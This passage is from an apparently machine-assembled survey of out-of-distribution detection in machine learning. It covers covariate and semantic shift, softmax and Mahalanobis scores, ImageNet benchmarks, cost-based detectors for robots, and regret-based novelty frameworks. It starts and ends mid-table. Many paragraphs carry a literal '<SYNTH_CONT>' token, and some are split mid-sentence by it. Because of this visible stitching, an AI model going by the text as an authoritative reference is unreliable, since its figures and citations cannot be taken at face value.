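| KNN | 74.1 | 50.0 | 77.4 |

The first two columns of scores use photographs of the same breeds and differ only in the training labels. All ten detectors fell to between 48.4% and 52.3% when the network had learned one class for all dogs, and longer training did not help. The KNN result goes further than the proof, because KNN judges an image by how close its internal features are to those of the training images. Differences between breeds had apparently almost vanished from those features too.

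Whether 50% is a failure depends on what the detector is used for. An app that only has to find dogs in photographs should accept a beagle, as full-spectrum detection requires. A vet choosing a drug that is dangerous to one breed would want a warning about that breed, which none of the ten detectors could give. Long and colleagues make the same point about backgrounds, which belong to the covariate space in object recognition but not in scene recognition.

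### Near and far by difficulty

The variety of ImageNet's labels also led Zhang and colleagues to sort its new classes by difficulty instead of content. Their near-OOD group consists of SSB-hard, with 49,000 images in 980 classes, and NINCO, with 5,879 hand-selected images. The far-OOD group contains plants and animals, textures and assorted objects.

Near-OOD therefore means something different on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, it describes how hard the images were for the detectors of the time, so a better detector could make the same images "far". Sorting by content does not always put the harder images in the near group. On CIFAR-100, where Zhang and colleagues did sort by content, softmax scored 80.27% on near-OOD and 77.76% on far-OOD, so the digits, textures and scenes were slightly harder to detect than the unfamiliar objects. Difficulty also depends on the detector. On ImageNet-200,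 the RankFeat method scored 56.92% on near-OOD and only 38.22% on far-OOD.

Each near-OOD group also includes a dataset from the same source as the training images, which keeps differences in style small. A low near-OOD score may therefore reflect the lack of style clues as much as the similarity of the classes.

Long and colleagues avoid ranking images by difficulty in their graded benchmark because, they argue, a classifier trained only on the known classes may be a poor judge of images outside them. They instead use CLIP as a "referee", assuming that it has seen enough of everything. The resulting distances depend on CLIP rather than on the detectors under test.

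The same habit has spread to covariate shift. Gabetni, Rocchi and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo-Labeling for Robust Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, divide changes of appearance into near and far, and say that the division mainly reflects difficulty rather than a measured distance. Neither version accounts for how much a missed detection would matter. A robot might find wet dirt very hard to tell from dry dirt, but missing the difference would do no harm.

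### Should a detector flag nightfall?

Researchers who agree on the definition of covariate shift still disagree about whether a detector should flag it. Zhang and colleagues think it should not, for two reasons. First, a person sorting pictures of dogs and cars would not call a blurred dog unknown. Second, a classifier usually withholds its answer when the detector flags an image, so each needless flag discards an answer that may have been right. Both reasons assume that the system's purpose is to classify images, and that flagging an image means not classifying it.

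*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han) argues for flagging both kinds of shift separately. Its example is a driving system that learned to recognise cars by day. The system should raise a semantic alarm at its first bicycle and a covariate alarm on its first night, when cars still belong to the same class but the system will probably recognise them less reliably. This assumes that somebody will act on the warning, for instance by slowing the car down.

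Separate alarms for semantic and covariate shift require two scores that respond to different things, and current detectors don't provide them. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the energy score reached 87.04% at separating ImageNet photographs from artistic renditions of known classes. It reached 68.05% for corrupted photographs, and 79.76% and 74.96% for easier and harder sets of new classes. A high energy score could therefore mean either a new class or a drawing of a known one.

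Safety engineers draw the boundary in yet another place. Hodge and colleagues start from the operational design domain, the written description of the conditions in which a system is meant to work, which might include limits on rain or wind speed. Engineers can only vouch for the system's safety inside these limits, so they need to know when it has left them, even if every object in view is familiar. The paper's examples of covariate shift include a camera that starts to blur, a temperature module that confuses Fahrenheit with Celsius, and a car built for American roads that an owner imports to Britain.

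On this view, night is outside the domain if the engineers specified daytime driving. If they specified driving at all hours but collected too few night photographs, night is inside the domain but outside what the model has learned. Both cases should be flagged, but in the first the car should not be driving at all, and in the second the engineers need more data. A fully autonomous car must drive anywhere, so its domain is the whole world and the only things left to flag are gaps in what the model has learned.

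Hodge and colleagues' definition of semantic shift also includes some changes of purpose. A cleaning robot and a medical delivery robot in the same hospital encounter different things because they do different jobs. The definition also covers cases where the inputs stay the same but a label's meaning changes. For example, the delivery robot's designer might decide to protect a strip of grass that she used to let the robot cross, a change that, like the seedlings, does not show on camera.

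In some applications, the goal is to detect covariate shift. Gabetni and colleagues mention the detection of AI-generated images. A generated picture of a cat is still correctly labelled "cat", but someone checking for fakes needs to know that it isn't a photograph. They also mention finance, healthcare and sensors, where a gradual drift in the data can be a sign that predictions are becoming unreliable.

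Small shifts are hard to detect from single images, however good the detector. If ordinary and shifted images are equally common, Gabetni and colleagues note, the lowest possible error rate is

½ × (1 − TV),

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. With a TV of 0.2, even a perfect method would misjudge 40% of images. Tolerating such a shift may be the only practical choice for one image at a time, although a monitor that watches thousands of images could still notice the drift.

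A detector that accepts all covariate-shifted inputs will make mistakes, and so will one that rejects them all. Baek, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, displayed 2,000 ImageNet pictures on a screen in a dark room and took 202,000 photographs of them, varying the lights and the camera settings. The photographs' OOD scores ranged from values typical of familiar images to values typical of new classes. With the lights on, one standard network classified 79.0% of the photographs correctly at the best settings and 4.5% at the worst. Some photographs had lost the features that made the object recognisable. A completely black photograph of a dog is identical to a completely black photograph of a car, so in such cases it means little to say that covariate shift leaves the correct label unchanged.

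Wang, Vaze and Han propose a compromise called outlier-aware accuracy. The detector earns credit for accepting an image only if the classifier labels it correctly, and for flagging a shifted image only if the classifier would have got it wrong. Accepting a blurred dog that the classifier recognises is correct, and so is flagging one that the classifier takes for a cat. Averaged over all thresholds, softmax scored 0.661 out of 1 and the energy score 0.655, so the more recent detector had no advantage. The measure settles the dispute by making the right response depend on the classifier's mistakes, so the right response to the same blurred dog can change from flagging to accepting when the classifier improves.

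## What do the detectors respond to?

Few detectors measure novelty directly, although people who debate which changes a detector should flag assume that its score tracks novelty of some kind. Most detectors compute their score from a classifier trained on the known classes, using either the features in its last hidden layer or the probabilities it assigns to the labels.

### Two families of score

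A neural network classifier first turns an image x into a list of numbers, its features e(x), and then computes a weighted sum of those features, the logit z_k, for each class k.

Feature-based detectors measure how far an image's features lie from those of the training images. The best-known example is the Mahalanobis score:

D(x) = min over classes c of (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c).

Here μ_c is the average feature list of the training images in class c, and the matrix Σ describes how much the features vary around those averages. If the features vary independently, D(x) is the sum of the squared differences between the image's features and those of the nearest class average, with each difference measured in standard deviations. A difference of a given size therefore adds more to D(x) when the feature normally varies little.

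Uncertainty-based detectors use the logits. Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline turns them into probabilities with the softmax function and subtracts the largest from 1:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)), OOD score = 1 − max p_k.

If the logits for airplane, cat and truck are 0, 5 and 0, the probability of "cat" is 98.7% and the OOD score is 0.013.

### What a classifier has no reason to learn

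Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that neither family of detectors tests whether an input comes from a different distribution. One family measures whether the input's features are unusual, and the other measures whether the classifier is uncertain which known label applies. An input from a new class can have ordinary features, and the classifier can label it confidently.

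The argument is that training adjusts a network to tell its own classes apart, so a feature that doesn't help with this brings no benefit, even if it would clearly distinguish a class the network hasn't seen. The features of a new class can therefore overlap with those of an old one. When they do, the softmax score also fails, because the logits depend only on the features.

Li and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on the airplane, cat and truck classes of CIFAR-10. It classified 95% of test images correctly. When they tested it on dogs, its features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with its features for cats, and the Mahalanobis score separated dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of only 53.7%. A network can tell cats from airplanes and trucks without any feature that distinguishes cats from dogs. In a similar test, they trained a small network on only cars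 and trucks. It labelled dogs as trucks, with the same spread of confidence as for real trucks.

Long and colleagues' networks lost the differences between dog breeds for the same reason. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) discusses the extreme case, called neural collapse, in which all images of a class shrink to a single point in feature space. Three points lie in a plane, so a network with 512 features and three classes would use two directions and leave the other 510 unused.

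*Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) studies training sets made up of one kind of image, such as chest X-rays. Knowing that an image is an X-ray would help a detector reject a holiday photograph, but it doesn't help to diagnose a disease. The paper proves that a perfectly compressed representation would retain no information about the kind of image. Real networks compress less than the proofs assume, so the amount they retain has to be measured.

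### Finding the right directions

Li and colleagues tested how well a network's features separate familiar images from new classes. They took features from four networks trained on ImageNet-1K and trained a linear classifier, the Oracle, on labelled examples of both groups. A detector in use would never have labelled examples of the new classes, but the Oracle still could not cleanly separate held-out images in the harder datasets. Li and colleagues call its shortfall from a perfect AUROC irreducible error, because no feature-based detector can distinguish inputs whose features coincide. The name is a little strong, since the Oracle draws a flat boundary and a curved one might separate groups that a flat one can't.

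Detectors can have trouble using information that a network's features retain. Suppose a network has 100 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean of a new class differs from that of the nearest known class by 3 in just one feature. A detector that used only that feature would reach an AUROC of about 97%. The Mahalanobis score instead adds up the squared distances from the class mean in all 100 features. This total averages 100 for familiar images, with a standard deviation of about 14, and 109 for the new class, so the AUROC falls to about 67%.

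The same effect appears in real networks. Li and colleagues applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, to familiar and new images together. They kept the leading 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, whichever gave the best result, and the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score rose by over ten points on average. For vision transformers, a newer kind of network, the increase closed nearly all of the gap to the Oracle.

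Choosing the directions requires examples of the novelty to be detected, and the choice does not carry over to other kinds of novelty. With a small vision transformer, the 32 directions chosen to detect one set of new classes improved detection of that set but made the same score much worse at detecting textures and wildlife photographs. A designer therefore can't tell which directions to keep without knowing what kind of novelty will appear.

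*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) reports a similar gap for text and scanned documents. In one test, the new class was newsgroup posts about Mac hardware. Every detector that had seen only familiar posts scored between 0.51 and 0.60, while a linear reader trained with labels scored 0.88. Across 19 such settings, the linear reader scored between 0.87 and 1.00, and no ordinary detector closed the gap. Most of the information was present in these cases, which suggests that the detectors failed more because of the choice of direction than because of missing features.

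Balachandran also shows that an error in the benchmark can cause a very low score. A detector scored 0.326 at flagging office memos in a collection of documents, far worse than guessing. The network had trained on memos, and memos were still among the examples that defined "familiar" for the detector, so accepting them was correct. After Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the network, the score was 0.911. A check for this kind of error flagged only one of 24 standard pairs of image datasets, CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, which Balachandran considers hard rather than faulty. Such errors therefore don't explain the low near-OOD scores on the usual benchmarks.

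### Confidence and familiarity

The softmax score has problems even when the features are good. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several of its classes, and a classifier may reasonably divide its probability among them. When Li and colleagues used only such photographs as the familiar images, the AUROC against new classes was about 60%. Networks also gave confident labels to unfamiliar pictures of striped patterns, and the uncertainty scores did no better than guessing on these. Across 14 networks and three sets of new classes, a softmax threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted 66.5% of new ones.

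Li and colleagues tested a language model on sentence pairs from image captions, after it had been trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. At the same threshold, the softmax score accepted 95.6% of the caption pairs, which they count as errors. These acceptances could also be read as correct, because the caption dataset uses the same three labels. The shift is therefore a covariate shift, and full-spectrum detection would require the detector to accept the pairs.

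Some researchers recommend using a different kind of uncertainty, doubt about which classifier the training data support. It can be estimated by training several networks and measuring how much they disagree. Li and colleagues object that this doubt shrinks as the training set grows and would vanish with unlimited data, although new classes would still exist. When they tried a related method on a classifier of airplanes, dogs and trucks, detection got worse as they added training data.

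Modelling the training distribution doesn't solve the problem either. Li and colleagues give an example in which each input is a single number. Familiar values follow a bell curve centred on 0 and new values one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar values treats values far from 0 in either direction as more novel, and reaches an AUROC of about 86%. Treating higher values as more novel gives 92%, but only because it correctly assumes that new values tend to be higher. If they had been centred on −2, this rule would have scored 8%.

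A model of the training data can also be accurate about the wrong details. Suppose a training set is half dogs, spread evenly over 1,000 breeds, and half cats, spread evenly over ten. Each dog breed makes up 0.05% of the images and each cat breed 5%, so a model that tracks breeds assigns any dog a likelihood 100 times lower than any cat. Someone who wants to detect animals other than cats and dogs needs a model that ignores breed. Li and colleagues conclude that the definition of OOD is "ultimately user-defined", and add that even someone who knows what they want may find it hard to specify.

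### New classes in a familiar style

*ImageNet-OOD*, by William Yang, Byron Zhang and Olga Russakovsky, minimizes the difference in style that usually accompanies new classes. They took their new classes from ImageNet-21K because its images were collected the same way as those in ImageNet-1K. They discarded every class that was broader or narrower than a known one, such as "frozen dessert", which covers the known class "ice cream". They also dropped all living things because the label hierarchy is unreliable there. For example, it doesn't list cattle under "herbivore".

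They also removed classes that a classifier might reasonably treat as familiar. For example, a network trained only on dogs and vehicles may have learned to separate animals from vehicles, in which case a cat would fit its animal class. They then spent 20 hours picking classes by eye, to avoid lookalikes such as violas and violins, and six hours checking for mislabelled images. The resulting dataset has 31,807 images in 637 classes.

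The table shows AUROC in percent for six of the nine detectors tested, averaged over 13 networks. OpenImage-O contains new classes from a different source. In the last column, the restyled known classes of ImageNet-R count as familiar images.

| Detector | ImageNet-1K against OpenImage-O | ImageNet-1K against ImageNet-OOD | ImageNet-R against ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 84.6 | 79.8 | 48.0 |
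| Max-Logit | 87.9 | 80.5 | 40.4 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 79.9 | 38.9 |
| Mahalanobis | 76.0 | 64.8 | 37.8 |
| ViM | 88.9 | 79.8 | 35.9 |
| ASH-B | 90.1 | 79.5 | 46.2 |

ASH-B, a variant of ASH, beat softmax by 5.5 points on OpenImage-O but trailed it by 0.3 points on ImageNet-OOD, where none of the nine detectors beat softmax by more than 0.9 points. In the last column, every detector scored below 50%, and all the elaborate ones did worse than softmax.

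Zooming in on a photograph of an ostrich was enough to make some detectors rate it as much less familiar. Every score tested ranked the original as more familiar than 99% of the new-class images in ImageNet-OOD. In the zoomed-in version, the classifier still recognised the ostrich with 98% confidence, and the softmax score still ranked it as more familiar than 95.3% of the new-class images. The energy score ranked it above only 83.7% of them, and the ViM score, which combines features with logits, ranked it above 61.6%.

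The team also ran the detectors on untrained networks with random weights. These networks have learned no classes, so the detectors should do no better than chance. They did no better than chance on ImageNet-OOD, but they ranked blurred photographs as novel and noisy ones as familiar, so part of their response to appearance exists before any training.

Max-Logit uses the largest logit as its measure of familiarity. It had a small lead over softmax because it ranked misclassified familiar images higher, not because it ranked new classes lower. This is a drawback for catching mistakes, and Max-Logit scored 84.1% against 86.9% for softmax at separating correct answers from both errors and new classes.

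These results cover only convolutional networks, an older design than the transformer. The dataset also leaves out unfamiliar animals, which are among the hardest cases for a detector.

### Can better features help?

If the problem lies in what a network learns, changing the training might help. Training on images blended with AugMix improved Zhang and colleagues' full-spectrum results. It also helped on the standard near-OOD test for ImageNet-1K, raising softmax from 76.02% to 77.49% and ASH from 78.17% to 82.16%. Other ways of varying the images helped less, and one that alters their style slightly lowered the softmax score. However, these methods leave the labels unchanged, so training still puts little pressure on the network to learn what separates a cat from an unseen dog.

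Self-supervised learning trains a network without labels, on a task built from the images themselves, such as recognising two altered copies of the same picture. Zhang and colleagues found that a linear classifier on the features of DINOv2, a large self-supervised network, beat an ordinary ImageNet classifier of the same size on every detection test. Li and colleagues tested a bigger version, which still had over 5% irreducible error on new classes in the ImageNet style. With the softmax score, it accepted 56.2% of those images at the usual threshold, compared with 77.4% for ResNet-50. They also found that scores were much higher for networks whose earlier training had included the supposedly new classes, so some of the gains from large training sets may come from including the test classes.

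Yang, Yu and Desell (2025), in *Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?*, prove a limit on this remedy. Suppose an image consists of two independent parts, x₁ and x₂, and the self-set task depends only on x₁. Let z be a representation that keeps what the task needs and nothing more. Then

I(x₂; z) = 0,

where I is mutual information, so knowing z tells you nothing about x₂. If the labels depend only on x₂, no detector that works from z can tell known labels from new ones, and choosing a different set of known labels doesn't help.

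Their example uses photographs of faces, and the new classes are facial expressions. A self-supervised network responded little to mouths and eyebrows, and the detector failed. Complete independence is rare, but they show that errors stay high when the two parts are only weakly related. Benchmarks that take the new classes from a different dataset can hide the problem.

CLIP learns from captions, which mention far more than a list of classes does. *COOkeD* (Humblot-Renaux, Franchi and colleagues, 2025) compares CLIP, given only the names of the known classes, with a ResNet-18 classifier trained on images of those classes. It also averages the probabilities from these two models and a linear classifier on CLIP's features. The table gives near-OOD AUROC in percent.

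| Known classes | ResNet-18 | CLIP, class names only | Average of all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K | 77.66 | 75.06 | 82.22 |
| Land types in satellite images | 94.91 | 72.50 | 94.30 |
| Textures | 71.53 | 59.63 | 77.70 |

CLIP nearly matches the trained classifier on everyday objects but does much worse on satellite images and textures, which its training captions presumably cover less well. The combination is steadier than any single model, but it does not solve the full-spectrum problem. Its ImageNet score dropped to 68.12% when the familiar images included corrupted and restyled ones.

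Another approach is to look for information in the earlier layers, before the network discards it. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026) train a sparse autoencoder on each of several layers. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that describes a layer's activity using only a few active features at a time, in the hope that each feature will stand for one recognisable concept. Their detector, SAID, averages these descriptions over the training images of each class. It scores a new image by how closely its description matches the average for the class that the classifier predicts.

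On a vision transformer, SAID averaged 92.4% over eight sets of new classes, compared with 89.4% for the Mahalanobis score. Much of the gain came from easy sets such as handwritten digits and clothing. On the two near-OOD sets, SAID scored 72.6% and 87.3%, and an older variant of the Mahalanobis score scored 72.6% and 87.2%. On ResNet-50, SAID averaged 89.6%, compared with 89.3% for ViM, and it trailed Max-Logit by eight points on the harder near-OOD set.

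The extra layers don't separate content from style either. Karmacharya and colleagues count corrupted and restyled images as OOD, and the early layers help partly because they respond to corruption. A robot with this detector would probably stop for wet dirt. The concept labels may be more useful than the score because they give a person some idea of what the network detected. A separate model judged that the active concepts fitted familiar images better than shifted or new ones. The paper tested only images, and it notes that training an autoencoder for every layer takes a lot of compute.

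### From labels to rewards

A designed reward could shape a network's features much as labels do. If the delivery robot learns to predict its reward from camera images, training should favor features that separate the target, dirt and grass, because the reward depends on them. It should not favor features that separate the rare seedlings from ordinary grass, since both earn −0.2 per cell.

This suggests the conjecture that features learned to predict a designed reward may not encode things the designer never mentioned. Without that information, the robot would tolerate wet dirt, which is harmless, but it would also fail to detect the seedlings, which are relevant to the intended reward. An OOD score computed from those features would be low for both.

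The theorem of Yang, Yu and Desell supports the conjecture in the extreme case where the training task is the designed reward and the unmentioned feature is independent of everything the reward depends on. Real cases are messier, since a robot that also has to predict how its wheels will grip has another reason to notice the ground, and a camera system trained on many other images may already tell seedlings from grass. To test the conjecture, one could train a network on the designed reward alone and then give an Oracle labelled pictures of seedlings and grass. If the Oracle could easily use the network's features to tell them apart, the conjecture would fail in that case. Even then, the robot would need some way to know that the designer would care about this difference, among all those its features record.

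## Can novelty be sorted by its effect on the task?

Whether an input belongs to a new class depends on a list of labels, and a designer who has left something unspecified may have left it off the list too. Some researchers instead judge novelty by its consequences. They look at whether the model gets the input wrong, whether a robot does its job worse, or how far an action falls short of the best one available.

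### Inputs that the model gets wrong

Averly and Chao (2023), in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, judge an input by whether the deployed classifier labels it correctly, the same criterion used in outlier-aware accuracy. For a classifier f and an input x with correct label y, the detector should accept x if f(x) = y and reject it otherwise. It should therefore reject every image from a new class, since none of the classifier's labels is correct for it, and even a sharp photograph of a dog if the classifier labels it a cat.

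Two older positions are special cases of sorting novelty by its effect on the task. Full-spectrum detection accepts every shifted image of a known class, which is right if the classifier labels all of them correctly. Generalized ODIN treats every such image as OOD, which is right if the classifier labels all of them incorrectly. Real classifiers label some correctly and others incorrectly, as Averly and Chao found when they tested two networks on images of ImageNet classes. The table gives the percentage that each network labelled correctly.

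| Images of known classes | Standard ResNet-50 | CLIP's ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Newly collected photographs | 72.4 | 59.5 |
| Sketches | 24.1 | 35.5 |
| Renditions in other styles | 36.2 | 60.6 |
| Photographs selected because a classifier got them wrong | 0.0 | 22.8 |

Replacing the standard network with CLIP's changes at least 24% of the renditions from "reject" to "accept". Whether an image counts as OOD therefore depends on the model as well as the image.

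Averly and Chao then tested five detectors on several networks. They set each threshold to accept 95% of the familiar images that the network classified correctly. The softmax score was best at catching misclassified familiar images on every network, and generally best at telling correctly classified shifted images from misclassified ones. No detector was best at catching new classes on every network. Softmax lagged behind other detectors at this on the most accurate networks but did best on CLIP's ResNet-50.

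More accurate classifiers usually made mistakes that were easier to detect. One exception was a ResNet-50 trained with a newer recipe. It was more accurate than many of the others, but its mistakes were harder to detect. Averly and Chao suspect that some training tricks make networks overconfident.

Under this definition, retraining the classifier changes which images are OOD, so researchers cannot fix the list in advance, and two classifiers are tested on different tasks. Some images from the training distribution count as OOD, so the name no longer fits well. The definition also still relies on labels. The robot's classifier makes a mistake by calling seedlings grass only if whoever labels the test photographs lists seedlings separately.

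All mistakes also count equally. If the robot's classifier mistook wet dirt for grass, the detector should reject the input, even though driving on would do no harm. Mistaking lava for dirt would count the same.

### World, observation and agent

*A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues, 2021) separates how new something is from how much it matters. The framework covers both classifiers and agents that act. An agent's only access to the world is an observation x = P(w), which its sensors and any processing outside the agent produce from the world state w. The agent chooses an action based on x and its internal state. The framework also keeps a record E of every world state so far, including those the agent doesn't remember.

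Someone then chooses a function D_w that measures how dissimilar two world states are for the task, and a threshold δ_w. A new state w′ is a world novelty if it is far from everything in the record:

min over w in E of D_w(w, w′) > δ_w.

Observation novelty uses the same test, but with its own threshold and a function D_o that compares states only as the sensors would show them. Agent novelty is whatever the agent treats as new, either because it cannot match the observation to any internal state or because it assigns the observation to a state reserved for novelty. A detector that flags an input produces agent novelty.

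The three can disagree, and Boult and colleagues name the combinations. The delivery robot could meet several of them:

| Case | New in the world? | New to the sensors? | New to the agent? | Name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robot sees lava and flags it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unanimous |
| The camera shows lava, but the robot takes it for dirt | Yes | Yes | No | Ignored |
| Seedlings look exactly like grass | Yes | No | No | Imperceptible |
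| A smear on the lens makes old ground look strange | No | Yes | Yes | Faux |

The first column of answers depends on the choice of D_w. The seedlings are new in the world only if whoever chose the function thought that the kind of plant matters, because two physically different states can have a dissimilarity of zero. *Identifying Information from Observations with Uncertainty and Novelty* (Prijatelj, Ireland and Scheirer, 2025) merges the three spaces into one general space and still lets a user choose a measure that ignores changes irrelevant to the task. Boult and colleagues advise care in deciding beforehand what matters to a task, because new states can affect it in unpredictable ways.

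### Regret and the word "nuisance"

Boult and colleagues use regret to measure how much a novelty matters. World regret is computed from the true state of the world, and observation regret only from sensor data. They call a novelty managed if its effect on regret is minimal. *Handwriting Recognition with Novelty* (Prijatelj, Grieggs and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a program that transcribes handwritten pages. A page in a new language that uses a familiar alphabet is a managed novelty, because the program can copy the letters about as well as before.

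Nuisance novelty is easy to misread, since an ordinary nuisance is an annoyance that does little harm. Boult and colleagues use the term for any novelty on which world regret and observation regret strongly disagree, in either direction:

| | Low observation regret | High observation regret |
|---|---|---|
| **Low world regret** | Managed: the robot drives over wet dirt as usual | Nuisance: a leaf hits the lens, and the robot's records show a collision |
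| **High world regret** | Nuisance: the robot crushes the seedlings, and the camera shows only grass | Regret on both counts: the robot drives into lava and the camera records the damage |

The seedlings are therefore a nuisance novelty, although the designer would consider their loss serious. Prijatelj, Grieggs and colleagues give an opposite example, in which the program keeps reading a stain as a letter. The stain raises the program's error rate but changes little about the page.

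### Balancing a pole

Boult and colleagues tested these ideas on CartPole, a standard task in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright on it. The world includes gravity, the length of the pole, the strength of each push and any sideways force on the cart. The agent observes only the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and rate of turning. The loss is 1 if the pole leans by more than 12 degrees or the cart goes too far from the centre, and 0 otherwise.

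They measure dissimilarity by putting an agent that plays optimally in the old world into the new one. At each step, they compare the agent's next observation with what the same push from the same position would have produced in the old world. The dissimilarity is the average squared difference, which is zero for two runs in the same world even if they start from different positions.

They then tested a nearly optimal agent that does not adapt. It simulates one step ahead using the old world's physics and chooses the push that should leave the pole closest to upright. It did just as well when gravity, the length of the pole or the strength of the push changed, except at extreme values. For example, a very weak push cannot hold the pole up, and a very strong one tips it over at once. A sideways force lowered its performance, and a stronger force lowered it further. Yet dissimilarity rose with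 changes in the strength of the push as well as in the sideways force.

An example with invented figures for a single step shows how this can happen. A positive angle means the pole leans right, and pushing the cart right tips the pole left.

| World | Lean after a left push | Lean after a right push | Better push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old world | +0.5° | −0.3° | Right |
| Pushes twice as strong | +0.9° | −0.7° | Right |
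| Sideways force to the right | +0.1° | −0.7° | Left |

The agent simulates the old world, so it pushes right in all three cases. In both new worlds it expects a lean of −0.3° and observes −0.7°, so the dissimilarity for this step is the same. Only the sideways force makes pushing left better, so only that change is reward-relevant, but the two changes can't be told apart by this dissimilarity.

Regret can be zero even when a novelty makes the task impossible. If the sideways force is greater than the force of a push, the pole will fall whatever the agent does. The best agent then loses as much as the actual one, so regret is 1 − 1 = 0. The novelty counts as managed, although the task has failed completely and a designer would probably want to know about it.

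World regret and observation regret are equal in CartPole because nothing hidden affects the pole. Boult and colleagues note that the two regrets could differ if an invisible pendulum sometimes hit the pole.

### Expected cost for robots

Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) similarly argue, in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, that engineers should judge unfamiliar inputs by their effect on the whole robot. In their example, a delivery drone is less likely to crash if it misses an unfamiliar breed of bird far away than if it misses a tree nearby. Unlike a classifier, which can decline to answer, a drone in the air must still act after detecting an unfamiliar input, and landing at once could put it on a busy road. The researchers propose research questions rather than a method, and they consider provable safety virtually unattainable without restrictive assumptions.

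Farid, Veer and colleagues (2021) obtain a narrower guarantee in *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*. They give a robot's policy a cost between 0 and 1 in each environment. Let C_D be the policy's average cost over the training distribution and C_D′ its average cost over the distribution it meets in use. They call the new environments OOD if C_D′ > C_D, so a change that lowers the average cost or leaves it the same does not count.

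Neither average is known exactly, so the method has two steps. During training, PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds how well a learned policy will do on fresh cases, supplies an upper limit C̄ on C_D. The limit is the average training cost plus a penalty that shrinks as the number of training environments grows and rises with how far training moved the policy from its starting point. The robot then tries n new environments, and the detector computes

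Δ = (average cost in the new environments) − γ − C̄, where γ = √(ln(1/δ′) / 2n).

The term γ allows for chance variation in a small sample, and δ′ is the probability of error that the user accepts for this step. If Δ is above zero, the detector classifies the environments as OOD.

In one experiment, a robot arm learned to pick up 500 simulated mugs, with a cost of 0 for success and 1 for failure. The upper limit on its expected cost was 0.1, with a 1% chance of being wrong, which leaves δ′ = 0.04 for a total false-alarm rate of 5%. If the arm then fails to lift three bowls out of three, γ is 0.73 and Δ = 1 − 0.73 − 0.10 = 0.17. This is above zero, so the detector raises the alarm. If the arm lifts one of the three, Δ falls to −0.17 and there is no alarm. On the real arm, the detector raised the alarm after three bowls.

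A second test, based on a lower limit for the training cost, lets the detector declare environments within-distribution. If neither test gives a verdict, the detector answers "unknown". With these settings, it wrongly declares OOD at most 5% of the time if the new environments are no harder than the old ones. A matching limit applies to declaring harder environments within-distribution. "Unknown" counts as neither error, so a detector that always gave this answer would satisfy both limits without ever detecting a harder environment.

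Farid and colleagues also trained a simulated drone to fly between obstacles, then changed the obstacles in a way that lowered its average cost by only 0.02. The softmax score flagged 100% of the test sets and Max-Logit flagged 98.6%, while the cost-based detectors flagged 0.1%. With a real drone, they used a fan to create wind, which does not appear in the depth images the policy receives. The cost-based detectors detected the change at full wind, which a detector that looked only at the policy's outputs could not have done.

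The cost-based detectors were slower to detect small increases in difficulty, where the softmax score and Max-Logit flagged more of the test sets. Cost-based detectors also need to observe costs before they can raise an alarm, which makes them of little use if a robot must first drive into lava several times. Farid and colleagues suggest predicting costs in future work. The statistics also assume that the new environments are independent draws from one distribution, but Sinha and colleagues point out that conditions within a single trip are correlated, since a vehicle usually meets one kind of weather at a time.

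Expected cost also misses novelties that make the task easier. *NovGrid* (Balloch, Lin and colleagues, 2022) sorts changes in a grid game by how they affect the length of the shortest solution. A barrier novelty makes it longer, as when a door that needed one key now needs two. A shortcut novelty makes it shorter, as when the door no longer needs a key or the lava becomes harmless. A delta novelty leaves the length the same, as when the door needs a different key.

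An agent that repeats its old route fails after the first and third of these key changes, so its cost rises. If the door no longer needs a key, the old route works as well as before, and a detector based on expected cost finds no change. Regret would rise, because it compares the old route with the new best one. The pot of gold on the delivery robot's path is similar, provided the loss function gives gold a value.

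### Which part of the interaction changed?

Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, classify shifts by their source instead of their effect. They write one step of an agent's experience as a product of five terms, where s is the state, o the observation, a the action, s′ the next state and r the reward:

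p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) · p(o | s) · p(a | s, o) · p(s′ | s, a) · p(r | s, a, s′).

The terms correspond to the starting state, the observation mechanism, the policy's implementation, the environment's dynamics and the reward mechanism. A shift occurs when the rule behind at least one of them changes. Obstacles that move one cell per step under a fixed rule don't cause a shift, but changing that rule does.

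An agent can't detect some shifts from observations alone. Suppose it starts on the left 70% of the time and its camera shows the true side. Later it starts on the left only 30% of the time, and the camera is mirrored. The agent still sees "left" 70% of the time. It can detect the change only by moving and seeing its movements reversed.

To compare the five kinds, Wibowo and colleagues trained three learning algorithms, DQN, A2C and PPO, to reach a target in a 30 by 30 grid with ten obstacles. They changed one component after 250 episodes and let learning continue for another 150. The experiment tested how well the algorithms adapt and included no OOD detectors. The score, from 0 to 1, combines the success rate around the shift, the success rate at the end and the recovery time. The table gives averages over five runs.

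| Component changed | Change | DQN | A2C | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Start on the right side, not at the bottom | 0.449 | 0.716 | 0.569 |
| Observation | View shifted by one cell | 0.530 | 0.578 | 0.733 |
| Policy implementation | Action scores rounded to fixed steps | 0.756 | 0.736 | 0.777 |
| Dynamics | Obstacles start to move | 0.837 | 0.446 | 0.386 |
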